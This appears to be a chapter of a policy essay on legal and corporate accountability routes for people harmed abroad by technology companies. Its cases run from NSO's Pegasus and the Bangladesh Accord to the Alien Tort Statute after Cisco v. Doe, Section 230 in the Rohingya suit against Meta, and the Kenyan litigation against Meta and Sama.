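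Microsoft never looked at the contents of the archive, because it promises customers privacy. It relied on its own business records, and Smith thanked the *Guardian* for using sources who knew things the company couldn't find out itself. So Microsoft can ban mass surveillance in its terms of service and still have trouble detecting it. If no newspaper has sources inside a customer's intelligence agency, the ban may have no effect on that customer.

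Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for staff to report misuse. Its summary didn't mention that the head of Microsoft Israel had left after an internal investigation. A month earlier, EFF, an American digital rights group, had complained that the public had to guess at the connection between the two. Staff may hesitate to use the new channel after seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

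### When the vendor has little to lose

NSO Group, a privately held Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that takes over a target's phone. It has no consumer brand, and its customers are governments that value secrecy. In 2016 researchers found an attempt to put Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. More cases followed in other countries. In 2019 NSO got new owners and adopted a human rights policy, but in July 2021 a group of news organisations published evidence that governments were still using Pegasus against journalists and activists. Researchers later found infections on the phones of journalists in El Salvador that continued until November 2021.

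NSO made some response to the criticism. In 2021 it said it had turned down more than $300 million of possible sales on human rights grounds and cut off five customers since 2016. Outsiders couldn't check this because NSO kept its customer list secret. After five years of exposure, it was still selling to governments that hacked journalists' phones. The US government hurt NSO more than the exposure had when it blacklisted the company in November 2021.

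Microsoft is more exposed than NSO to pressure from employees and customers. It has many thousands of employees who can read about its contracts in the press and protest outside the office. It also sells to schools, hospitals and European governments that might be uneasy about mass surveillance. NSO sells spyware to governments, and a government looking to buy it may even read an exposé as proof that the product works. For a company like NSO, publicity matters mostly because it may lead another government to act.

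### Oversight boards, impact assessments and rankings

Some companies answer criticism by inviting outsiders to review them. Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 and pays for it through a trust. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In 2021 the Board recommended that Facebook translate its rules into Punjabi, and Meta did. Later that year the Board asked for an independent study of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hatred in Ethiopia, and Meta agreed only to assess whether a study was feasible. Translating a document is cheap, whereas a study of Ethiopia might have shown that Meta needed many more content moderators. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful posts, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily and without showing that it had studied the risks.

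A human rights impact assessment, often done by a hired consultancy, studies whom a company's products may harm, and it can lead the company to make changes. In 2022 the consultancy BSR found that Meta had software to detect hostile posts in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which helped explain why Meta removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta then built a Hebrew classifier. But after war broke out in October 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data to make the classifier work there.

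Impact assessments can also miss the main problem. Microsoft says it has long carried out regular assessments, including some for particular products and sensitive regions. But Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, and Microsoft investigated only after the press did.

Companies earn high rankings mostly for what they publish. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores technology companies on their policies, placed Twitter first among the largest platforms in April 2022. That November, Twitter's new owner dismissed its human rights team. The score probably described Twitter's policies accurately at the time, but it did not oblige the new owner to keep them.

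### From public outrage to a binding contract

Garment workers in Bangladesh got firmer protection after the Rana Plaza building on the outskirts of Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,000 people. A municipal engineer had declared the building unsafe the day before and recommended evacuation, according to Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman, but the garment factories inside called their workers back.

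Labour groups had already offered Western brands a binding safety agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse. Only two signed it, the German retailer Tchibo and the American company PVH, which did so after ABC News exposed how little it knew about its own suppliers. Gap negotiated for months and then refused because the commitments would be binding, according to WSR Network (2017), which campaigns for agreements of this kind. After the collapse, campaigners concentrated on H&M and then on its competitors. Forty brands initially signed the new version, called the Accord, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

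Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected factories and published what they found. Brands had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make repairs. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises, so brands were still bound after press coverage faded. One brand settled such a case in 2018 by paying $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

By May 2018 the Accord had helped make workplaces safer for over two million people. In a survey described on the LSE blog, factories under the Accord or the Alliance, a weaker North American scheme, also reported better wages and working conditions than other factories. Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, since large Western brands probably chose better factories. The Accord covered only 1,639 of Bangladesh's 3,498 export factories, according to Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?*.

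The brands were less willing to pay. Factory managers in the survey said they had to make expensive repairs without financial help. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) describes a "sourcing squeeze", in which brands push suppliers for lower prices and faster delivery, which leaves less money for wages. Workers still earned little and were afraid to report problems, according to the development news site Devex. More than a year after the Rana Plaza collapse, a fund for its victims had raised $17.9 million of its $40 million target. Only about half of the 29 brands with clothes in the building had contributed, though campaigners were asking for less than 0.2 percent of their combined yearly profits.

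The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety outlasted the outrage that produced it. Brands and unions signed a successor in 2018 and an international version in 2021, and have since extended it to Pakistan. An AI equivalent might commit a platform to a minimum number of Amharic-speaking reviewers and a deadline for answering urgent reports from local groups, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Compliance would be harder to check than factory fire safety, because the platform would have to share its staffing and error figures. No large AI company appears to have signed anything like this. After Myanmar, Facebook hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers, but it made no contract with anyone there and could cut their number at any time.

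## Lawsuits in the deployer's home country

People harmed by an AI system abroad have no contract like the Bangladesh Accord to enforce against its developer, so they usually have to sue for compensation. The developer's home country is an obvious place to do so because its courts have power over the developer, can seize its assets, and may be more independent than courts in the host state. But a foreign claimant has to overcome several obstacles, and failing at any one normally ends the case.

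### The hurdles

| Hurdle | What the victim needs | How a claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A court with power over the company and over this kind of dispute | The judge decides that the case belongs in another country |
| Cause of action | A law that gives the victim a right to sue | The law forbids the conduct but lets only the government enforce it |
| Immunity | A defendant whom the law doesn't shield | The defendant is a foreign government, or a platform that published someone else's post |
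| Time limit | A claim filed soon enough | Refugees take longer than two years to find a lawyer |
| Causation | Proof that the company's conduct led to the harm | Soldiers would have attacked the village anyway |
| Collection | A defendant with money within reach | The defendant leaves the country or goes bankrupt |

Someone with a 50 percent chance of clearing each of these six hurdles would collect money about once in 64 attempts, and someone with an 80 percent chance at each would collect about once in four. The hurdles aren't independent, since a good lawyer improves the odds at most of them, but the arithmetic still suggests why a reform that removes only one hurdle may do little for victims. Call-centre staff who lose their jobs to software fail at the second hurdle because no law gives them a right to sue the company that bought it.

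The longest record of such suits comes from the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 American law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over some violations of international law. In *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?*, Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle (2022) collected every case up to June 2021 with a published opinion. Their summary for the Transnational Litigation Blog counts 300 separate disputes, of which the plaintiffs won 52. Only 25 ended in a monetary award that no later court overturned. Plaintiffs appear to have collected on just six of those awards, and only in part. Another 33 cases settled before a judgment on the merits, more than half of them against corporations.

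Even if every settlement paid something, only about 39 of the 300 disputes, or 13 percent, brought in any money. The real share could be higher or lower, because the count leaves out suits that settled or failed before a judge published an opinion. But most victims never sue. If one harm in fifty led to a suit, and 13 percent of suits recovered the full loss, lawsuits would add less than 0.003 to the weight w.

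Most of the cases concerned harm outside the United States, in 95 countries. Historically, they failed most often because the judge found no violation of international law that the court could enforce, and next most often because the defendant was a government official with immunity. From 2013, the main reason was that the case had too little to do with the United States. People who had taken part in the suits seldom measured success in money. They talked about exposing wrongdoers and regaining their dignity, which a lawsuit can achieve even if it fails in court, but that kind of success affects a company only through publicity.

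### Cisco and Falun Gong

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court barred nearly everyone from bringing such lawsuits. In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party banned organisations of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, and began a violent campaign against its members. Members and their relatives sued Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, in 2011, alleging that it had knowingly designed the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system the Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture them.

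According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build such a system, so the party invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco marketed its products in China as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong and won the work in 2001. Its engineers in San Jose then built tools that identified members by their patterns of internet use. Cisco later added video surveillance, which worked with facial recognition to identify people at protests or religious gatherings. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' account of how officers used the results: they poured ice water over one man while bringing up his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously.

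Cisco denies the allegations. No court ever tested them, because the parties spent fifteen years arguing about whether the case could go ahead.

The Alien Tort Statute (1789) lets US federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for an injury "committed in violation of the law of nations", but it doesn't specify who has a right to sue, or for what. Courts hardly used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a former official over the torture and death of their son. The family won about $10 million but never collected it. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court let judges recognise new rights to sue under the statute on two conditions. The rule of international law had to be about as definite and widely accepted as the offences lawyers knew in 1789, and judges had to find it prudent to allow the suit, given its effects on foreign policy and other factors.

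The court narrowed the opening in later rulings. *Kiobel* (2013) barred claims over conduct abroad that had too little connection with the United States. *Jesner* (2018) barred suits against foreign corporations. *Nestlé* (2021) threw out a suit by men who said traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, because decisions made at an American headquarters weren't a sufficient connection. The claim against Cisco looked stronger on this point, since its engineers had allegedly done much of the work in California.

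On 23 June 2026 the justices ruled for Cisco by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that no new claim could ever pass the prudence test, because a court hearing one has to decide whether a foreign government committed atrocities, which always risks interfering with foreign policy. The majority also held that only Congress should create rights to sue, and that a judge who sees even one sound reason why Congress might hesitate must not create one. It took the Torture Victim Protection Act, a narrower law Congress passed in 1991, as a further reason for judges to leave the decision to Congress. Since victims can't sue over the torture itself under the older statute, they can't sue a company for assisting it either.

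The majority left alone three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage, and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The court also held, by eight votes to one, that the 1991 act covers someone who "subjects" a person to torture but not someone who helps the torturer.

Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, replied that Congress and the president had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, so a suit against an American company would hardly change relations with China. China had objected to an earlier case but filed nothing in this one. The Philippines and Papua New Guinea had asked American courts to hear suits about abuses in their countries. The dissent also makes a good historical argument: in 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, thought the statute covered Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish and French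 territory, an act that is not among the three offences. If judges may recognise a right to sue over piracy without further authorisation from Congress, it is hard to see why they may not do so for torture.

The majority's deference to Congress is consistent with how the court treats other laws, and it works reasonably well for Americans, who can ask Congress for a new right to sue. Falun Gong members in China can't vote for Congress. Neither could the foreigners who prompted the 1789 law, but they were diplomats whose governments could complain for them. For example, France's minister threatened to leave the country after an assault on a French official in Philadelphia. The victims in the Cisco case were unlikely to get such help, because the alleged torturer was their own government.

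### What is left after the ruling

Three Iraqis have already lost a $42 million award because of the ruling. In 2024 a jury found CACI, a Virginia company that the US government had hired for interrogation work, liable for conspiring in their torture at Abu Ghraib prison. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, the men filed the suit in 2008, and it survived more than twenty attempts to dismiss it. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 but reversed it on 28 August because of the Cisco decision. The court did not accept the men's argument that CACI had behaved like pirates by pursuing profit through cruelty and without official authority.

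Companies may also settle less often, according to the law firm White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026). Plaintiffs rarely won under the statute, but some received millions of dollars from companies that settled rather than risk a trial. Victims therefore lose more than the few court victories suggest.

Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, warns that the decision frees technology companies to help repressive governments, but this may overstate how much changed. *Kiobel* and *Nestlé* had already weakened the threat of these lawsuits, and Cisco allegedly bid for the Golden Shield around 2001, when lower courts were fairly open to them. But one alleged failure to deter is little evidence of how many sales the statute prevented, because sales that never happened have no victims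 who could sue.

The Falun Gong plaintiffs still have state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment. Both sides filed briefs on those claims on 2 September 2026, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose writer supports the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs argue that the Supreme Court removed only the judge-made right to sue, and that the Alien Tort Statute still lets federal courts hear a foreigner's ordinary injury claim if the injury also violated international law. Cisco answers that they raised this argument too late and that the Constitution doesn't allow it.

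If Cisco wins, the plaintiffs could try a California state court. That court would have to decide whether Californian or Chinese law applies, and the events are now more than fifteen years old. Victims can still use narrower federal laws. The 1991 act covers individuals who commit torture, and a law against human trafficking covers companies.

### The Rohingya and Section 230

The Rohingya refugees who sued Meta did so under ordinary California law rather than the Alien Tort Statute. Two women, suing on behalf of a much larger group, asked for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because it rewarded and promoted hateful posts and so incited people to attack their villages. They also complained that users could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English menu.

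The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed the two-year time limit. They sued in 2021, and the army's largest campaign against the Rohingya had begun in 2017. The limit was hard for them to meet because they had fled to other countries and much of the evidence about Facebook's decisions stayed inside the company until Haugen leaked it in 2021.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026 for a different reason. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) held that Meta was protected by Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for publishing what their users post. Under the court's earlier decisions, matching users with posts counts as part of publishing, even if an algorithm does it and the user didn't ask for the post. The judges added that Facebook's algorithm hadn't treated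 anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts that provoked a reaction.

The plaintiffs tried to avoid Section 230 by asking the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent. According to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*, they first had to show that Myanmar's laws expressed a real interest in holding platforms liable. Their own expert could find no case there about a social media company. One of the statutes they cited dealt with electronic signatures and data storage, and the other with harassment over telecoms networks. The court accepted that Myanmar had an interest in protecting its people from incitement but found too little evidence of that interest in the country's law.

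This reasoning protects people least where the host state has the fewest rules. The Rohingya could do little to get protective laws passed in Myanmar, which denies most of them citizenship and whose army carried out the attacks. They had no vote there or in the United States, which governs Facebook.

The court also treated the shortage of Burmese-speaking moderators as a publishing decision. Under this reading of Section 230, nobody can sue over a lack of moderators in their language. They may still be able to sue over an English menu for reporting posts, because in 2025 the same court allowed a claim against Twitter over a poor reporting system. The judges refused to consider this argument from the Rohingya plaintiffs because their opening brief mentioned the menu only once. Speakers of another language might do better if they argued the point more fully.

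All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far, though they felt bound by its earlier decisions. Judges Berzon and Fletcher would not extend protection to a platform's recommendations. Judge Nelson would deny protection to modern personalised algorithms but distinguished them from the older algorithm in this case, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Nelson also doubted that Facebook is a "product" under California law.

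In May the plaintiffs asked for a new hearing before eleven judges (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*), and no decision appears to have followed. A new reading of Section 230 might not save the case anyway, because the appeals judges never said the trial judge was wrong about the time limit, as Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. Goldman thinks they should have decided that question first. Goldman also defends a broad Section 230 and sees choosing what to show readers as exactly what publishers do.

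Section 230 may protect chatbot developers less than it protected Meta, because it covers information provided by someone else and a chatbot composes its own answers. A Kenyan patient who sued an American developer over bad medical advice might therefore overcome an immunity defense, but the developer could still argue that the case belonged in Kenya.

### Meta's settlement with American states

In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with American states worth up to $18 billion, roughly a month of its revenue, over harm to young users. It also promised new safeguards, but only in the United States. The Rohingya, who alleged that Facebook had contributed to a genocide, have received nothing from their American suit.

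Gonzalez Rogers, who dismissed the Rohingya suit, also oversees thousands of American suits that accuse social media companies of addicting children, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal of Section 230* (2026). Meta invoked Section 230 in those suits too, and the judge ruled that it blocked some of the claims but not others, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Meta appealed, but the Ninth Circuit decided that it was too early to intervene. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that this decision left 2,400 suits free to continue, and that four states were due to press a demand for $1.4 trillion on 18 August.

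But the cases differ in ways unrelated to votes. The states objected to features Meta designed to keep children on its apps, and to what it told the public about them. The Rohingya case depended on violent posts by other people, which is closer to what Section 230 was written to cover. Children still use the products the states sued over, so time limits on suing were less of a problem. It is also easier to connect an app's design to a teenager's lost sleep than to prove that a village would have survived without Facebook.

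Americans who sue platforms over other users' posts often lose too. Section 230 blocked a suit against the dating app Grindr for matching a minor with adults, and Berzon listed that case among the results the court should reconsider. An American making the Rohingya plaintiffs' legal arguments would probably have lost in the same court.

Political voice explains more about who brought the cases. State attorneys general are mostly elected, and the children's parents are among their voters. These officials can demand documents and spend public money on years of litigation, and a company that wants to end the litigation can settle with many of them at once. No official had the job of suing Facebook for the Rohingya, so two refugees had to sue through a private law firm.

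Political voice best explains the limits of the safeguards. The states bargained for their own residents and had little authority to ask for more. Changes to an app's design are mostly software, so once Meta has built them for American teenagers, it could give them to teenagers in Brazil or Indonesia at little extra cost. The settlement limits the changes to the United States, which makes a safeguard that could have been shared a separable one. Meta may extend the changes later, since other governments are likely to ask for them. A lawsuit by teenagers abroad over the same features in the same court would test the role of votes more directly.

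### Parent companies in Britain and Canada

Courts in Britain and Canada have become more open to foreign victims, while American courts have become less so. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers said their water had been polluted by a copper mine owned by a Zambian subsidiary of Vedanta, a British company. The UK Supreme Court let them sue the parent in England because the parent had published safety standards for the whole group and had arguably taken responsibility for enforcing them. The court thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but the villagers couldn't afford such a large case there or find lawyers with the resources to run it. Vedanta settled in 2021 for an undisclosed sum.

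*Okpabi v. Shell* (2021) concerned more than 40,000 Nigerians whose land and water were damaged by oil spills. The lower courts had dismissed the case against the British parent before the Nigerians could see Shell's internal documents. The Supreme Court said this was a mistake, because those documents would show how far the parent had managed its subsidiary's operations. The Nigerians first sued in 2015, and the full trial was not due until 2027.

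Victims can also win at trial. In November 2025 the High Court in London found the mining company BHP liable for the collapse of a Brazilian dam ten years earlier, in a case with hundreds of thousands of claimants. But new claimants may find it harder to sue in English courts. Since Brexit, judges can send a case against a British company abroad merely because a foreign court is more suitable, which EU rules used to prevent.

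The Supreme Court of Canada reached almost the opposite result from the Cisco ruling in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean refugees said they had done forced labour at a mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. By five votes to four, the court refused to throw out claims based directly on international law. The majority thought judges could develop the common law to provide a remedy, whereas the American justices left that to the legislature. Nevsun settled later that year, so no court decided whether the refugees were right.

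This approach could help victims when a company's headquarters controls what a local subsidiary does. A British parent that set the rules for moderating posts in Amharic, and decided how many reviewers to pay for, would look much like Vedanta. It does less for people harmed by a developer's independent customers. Meta doesn't manage the Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on its Llama model, and a company that sells cameras doesn't manage the police who use them. The largest AI developers are American, so British and Canadian courts may lack jurisdiction over the parent.

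The doctrine also exposes a parent company to more liability if it promises to supervise safety abroad than if it leaves its subsidiaries alone. Some companies might respond by promising less.

### Laws that require companies to look for harm

French law deals with this problem by making supervision compulsory. Since 2017, French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, have had to publish a "vigilance plan". The plan must identify serious risks to human rights, health and the environment from the company, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers, and set out how the company will prevent them. Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to order a better plan. Victims can claim damages if they can prove that a proper plan would have prevented their injury.

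The courts have moved slowly. The first judgment on whether a plan was good enough came in 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its assessment of risks. The workers at issue were in France, and the court awarded no damages. The law is broad enough to cover Thales, the French company whose components ended up in Pakistan's firewall, but it mentions subsidiaries and suppliers and doesn't directly mention customers. A Pakistani journalist would therefore have to persuade a judge that surveillance by the Pakistani government was a risk arising from Thales's own business.

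In 2024 the European Union adopted a similar law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, for all its members. Companies lobbied against the cost, and in February 2026 the EU cut the directive back before it had taken effect.

| | As adopted in 2024 | As narrowed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
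| Foreign companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| First companies have to comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Victims' right to damages | An EU-wide rule | Left to each member state |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

Meta, Microsoft and Google earn enough in Europe to stay above the higher threshold. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so a 3 percent fine would be about $6 billion. That is a serious threat in theory, and it wouldn't depend on a refugee finding a lawyer. A smaller surveillance vendor falls outside the directive.

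The directive also covers some AI harms much better than others. It applies to a company's own operations and its suppliers, so a platform would have to consider moderators who work for a contractor in Nairobi, and arguably people harmed by failures in its own moderation. It mostly does not cover what customers do with a product after the sale. Its rules on distribution also exclude goods that need an export licence once a government has approved the export, which exempts much of the surveillance trade. Victims abroad will depend on whether European regulators take up their cases and whether the relevant member state's law lets them sue.

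### When a powerful company sues

Foreign victims do better when the same act also harms a rich company. In 2019 NSO, the Israeli spyware vendor, used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to the phones of about 1,400 people in many countries, including journalists and human rights activists. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in California, Meta's home state.

NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. American courts rejected this, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023. In December 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found that NSO had broken federal and California laws against hacking, as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. WhatsApp had a clear cause of action because the intrusion went through its servers. It also had its engineers' records as evidence and could afford to litigate for more than five years.

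In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of dealing with the attack and about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. In October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or about $4 million, because she thought the Constitution didn't allow a higher ratio in this case. The total came to less than $3,200 for each hacked phone, which a spyware vendor could treat as an ordinary cost of business.

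Hamilton's order permanently barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp mattered more. NSO, which had warned that such an order could put it out of business, appealed. The order protects WhatsApp users everywhere, including people who could never have sued, but it doesn't stop NSO from getting into a phone through another app or a rival vendor from attacking WhatsApp.

The compensation covered WhatsApp's costs, such as its engineers' time, but not the harm to the people whose messages NSO's customers had read. WhatsApp's interests matched theirs because Pegasus damaged a product that WhatsApp markets as private. But Meta, which owns both WhatsApp and Facebook, would hardly sue over harm that Facebook had caused.

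Journalists from *El Faro*, a news outlet in El Salvador, had to bring their own suit against NSO after researchers found Pegasus on their phones. They filed in the same federal district in California, where a different judge dismissed the case in 2024, saying it belonged in another country. An appeals court revived it in July 2025, two months after the jury's award to WhatsApp, and the journalists went back to arguing about whether an American court should hear the case.

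## Courts and regulators where the harm occurs

The judge who dismissed the *El Faro* journalists' suit against NSO said the case belonged in another country. Some victims go to courts and regulators outside the company's home state, usually where the harm occurred. A government there may depend on the victims' votes, but it has to get a foreign company to obey.

### What gives a host state leverage

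A company that receives a demand from a host state can comply, stay and refuse, or leave. Let C be the cost of complying, F the penalty the state could actually collect if the company refused, and M the profit the company would lose by leaving. Complying is the company's best option only if

C < min(F, M)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose a market earns a company $20 million a year and the state could collect $5 million in fines. The company will make a change that costs $4 million, but it would rather pay the fine than make one that costs $8 million. If the state can block the service, refusing costs the company the whole market, so F rises to $20 million. Beyond that point, larger fines achieve nothing because the company would leave.

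Market size therefore limits what a small or poor country can demand. In late 2020, Facebook's revenue in most of the world was $3 per user per quarter. At that rate, a country with 10 million users would bring in about $120 million a year, and the profit would be smaller. A company may also resist a cheap change if it expects many other countries to ask for the same thing.

Local staff and assets raise F because a court can freeze a bank account or summon a manager. A company can remove them by closing its office or hiring through a contractor. Control of the telecoms network is harder to escape, though users can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location.

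A government's threat to block a service also has to be credible. Blocking a popular service angers the government's own voters, and the company may withdraw the service first. After Canada passed a law to make platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in 2023.

### A killing in Ethiopia and a court in Nairobi

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His father had been shot outside his home in Ethiopia after Facebook users attacked him in posts. The other petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International and lives in Kenya. Gathimba reports that Tekle feels unable to go home because people posted false accusations that he was an agent of the Tigray People's Liberation Front.

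The plaintiffs suing Meta in Kenya want it to set up a restitution fund of about $2.4 billion for victims of hatred and violence incited on Facebook (allAfrica, *Kenya*). They also want it to stop its algorithm from promoting hate speech (Reuters, *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence*) and to hire enough moderators for East and Southern Africa (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025). The fund would equal about four days of Meta's 2025 revenue, but twenty years of its revenue from a country with 10 million users. If Meta cared only about its income from such a country, it would leave rather than pay.

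Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is an American company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that Kenya's constitution doesn't apply abroad. It also pointed to Facebook's terms of service, which send disputes to courts in California. A year later, the federal appeals court there held that Section 230 protected Meta from the Rohingya refugees' claims, so the Ethiopians would probably have lost in California.

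On 3 April 2025, in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's challenge to its jurisdiction and held that it could consider whether acts or omissions by moderators in Kenya had affected human rights in other countries. The petitioners' main link to Kenya was the Nairobi centre where staff of Sama, a Meta contractor, had reviewed Facebook posts from much of Africa, including posts in Amharic. Meta had pointed out that Sama stopped this work in March 2023, but that was three months after the petitioners sued.

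The ruling is narrower than some people celebrating it suggested. A Kenyan judge dismisses a claim at this stage only if it is hopeless, and this judge did not decide whether Meta caused the killing. The judge sent the case to a bench of at least three judges. The questions before them include how far the court's power reaches when a digital decision made in Kenya does harm elsewhere, and whether Meta's AI intentionally discriminates between regions of the world. Few courts have had to decide the second question.

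Neither Meareg nor his father had a vote in Kenya, so they were non-constituents there too. They got a hearing because Kenya has courts that will rule against a powerful company and because Meta had sent the review work to Nairobi. If Meta had reviewed Amharic posts from Dublin, the case would have been much weaker. A company that wanted to avoid such suits could put its reviewers in a country with more compliant courts, or replace them with software that has no obvious location.

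Amnesty International USA reports that Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence that the petitioners want to add on 12 November 2026, and it appears not to have ruled on that evidence since. Nearly four years after the suit began, no court has examined the merits. Gathimba writes that the 2022 truce in Tigray has collapsed, so the petitioners may still be waiting for better moderation during another war.

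Even if the plaintiffs win in Kenya, they may have to collect the money in the United States. California's courts generally recognise foreign money judgments, but they can refuse if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant, so Meta could again argue that the Kenyan court had none. The state's recognition law doesn't cover an order to change an algorithm. Kenya would have to enforce such an order itself, through fines or a threat to block Facebook.

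### The moderators' own lawsuits

The people who reviewed the posts are also suing. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked for Sama in Nairobi, accused Sama and Meta of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union suppression. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In February 2023 a labour judge kept Meta in the case, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

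Meta can't remove this link just by changing contractors, because it would also have to stop selling advertisements to Kenyans. The reasoning helps people whose claims arise in Kenya, but it would be less help to an Ethiopian whose only connection to the country was a closed review centre.

In January 2023 Sama and Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre. More than 180 moderators lost their jobs and sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. A judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", in part because they used its software to do their work. In June 2023 the court ordered interim pay and psychological care for them.

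That August Meta agreed to mediation, which was supposed to take 21 days. The talks failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time" by repeatedly asking for extensions. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but the court declined. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed both labour cases against Meta to go ahead, and in March 2026 Nothias still described them as ongoing.

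Delay saves a defendant money. If a company can earn 8 percent a year, putting off a $100 million payment for five years reduces its cost to about $68 million in today's money, unless the court adds interest. Witnesses also move away, and claimants who need money may settle for less. Many of the moderators were foreigners who lost their work permits along with their jobs, so waiting in Nairobi was especially hard for them.

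More suits have followed anyway. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators sued in August 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million). The Oversight Lab, which Mutemi runs, wants compensation, official investigations and stricter outsourcing rules, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

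### Whether Kenya's government took the company's side

Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The best evidence is a bill the government proposed in November 2024, two months after the appeal ruling. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinationals, says in *Kenya* that the bill would make outsourcing contractors responsible for any claims their workers bring over their employment contracts. SOMO concludes that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta.

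President William Ruto explained the change openly at a town hall meeting that December. Sama's legal troubles had "really bothered me", he said, and the company had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He promised Sama that nobody would take it to court again "on any matter". The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot, called the change the industry's "ask to us as a country".

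These statements show that the government was trying to help the outsourcing industry, but not that Meta asked for the bill, which Meta denies. SOMO suggests that Meta may not have needed to ask, since its contractors could threaten to leave on its behalf.

The bill would also differ from what Ruto promised. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes it as a measure against the contractors, who could no longer defend themselves by saying that their client was the one who benefited from the work. That would help a worker claiming unpaid wages, but for a worker with a serious psychological injury, it matters more whether Meta can be made to pay, because a contractor has far less money and can move. The wording SOMO quotes doesn't expressly rule out a claim against the client, so judges who have already called Meta the true employer might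 still allow one.

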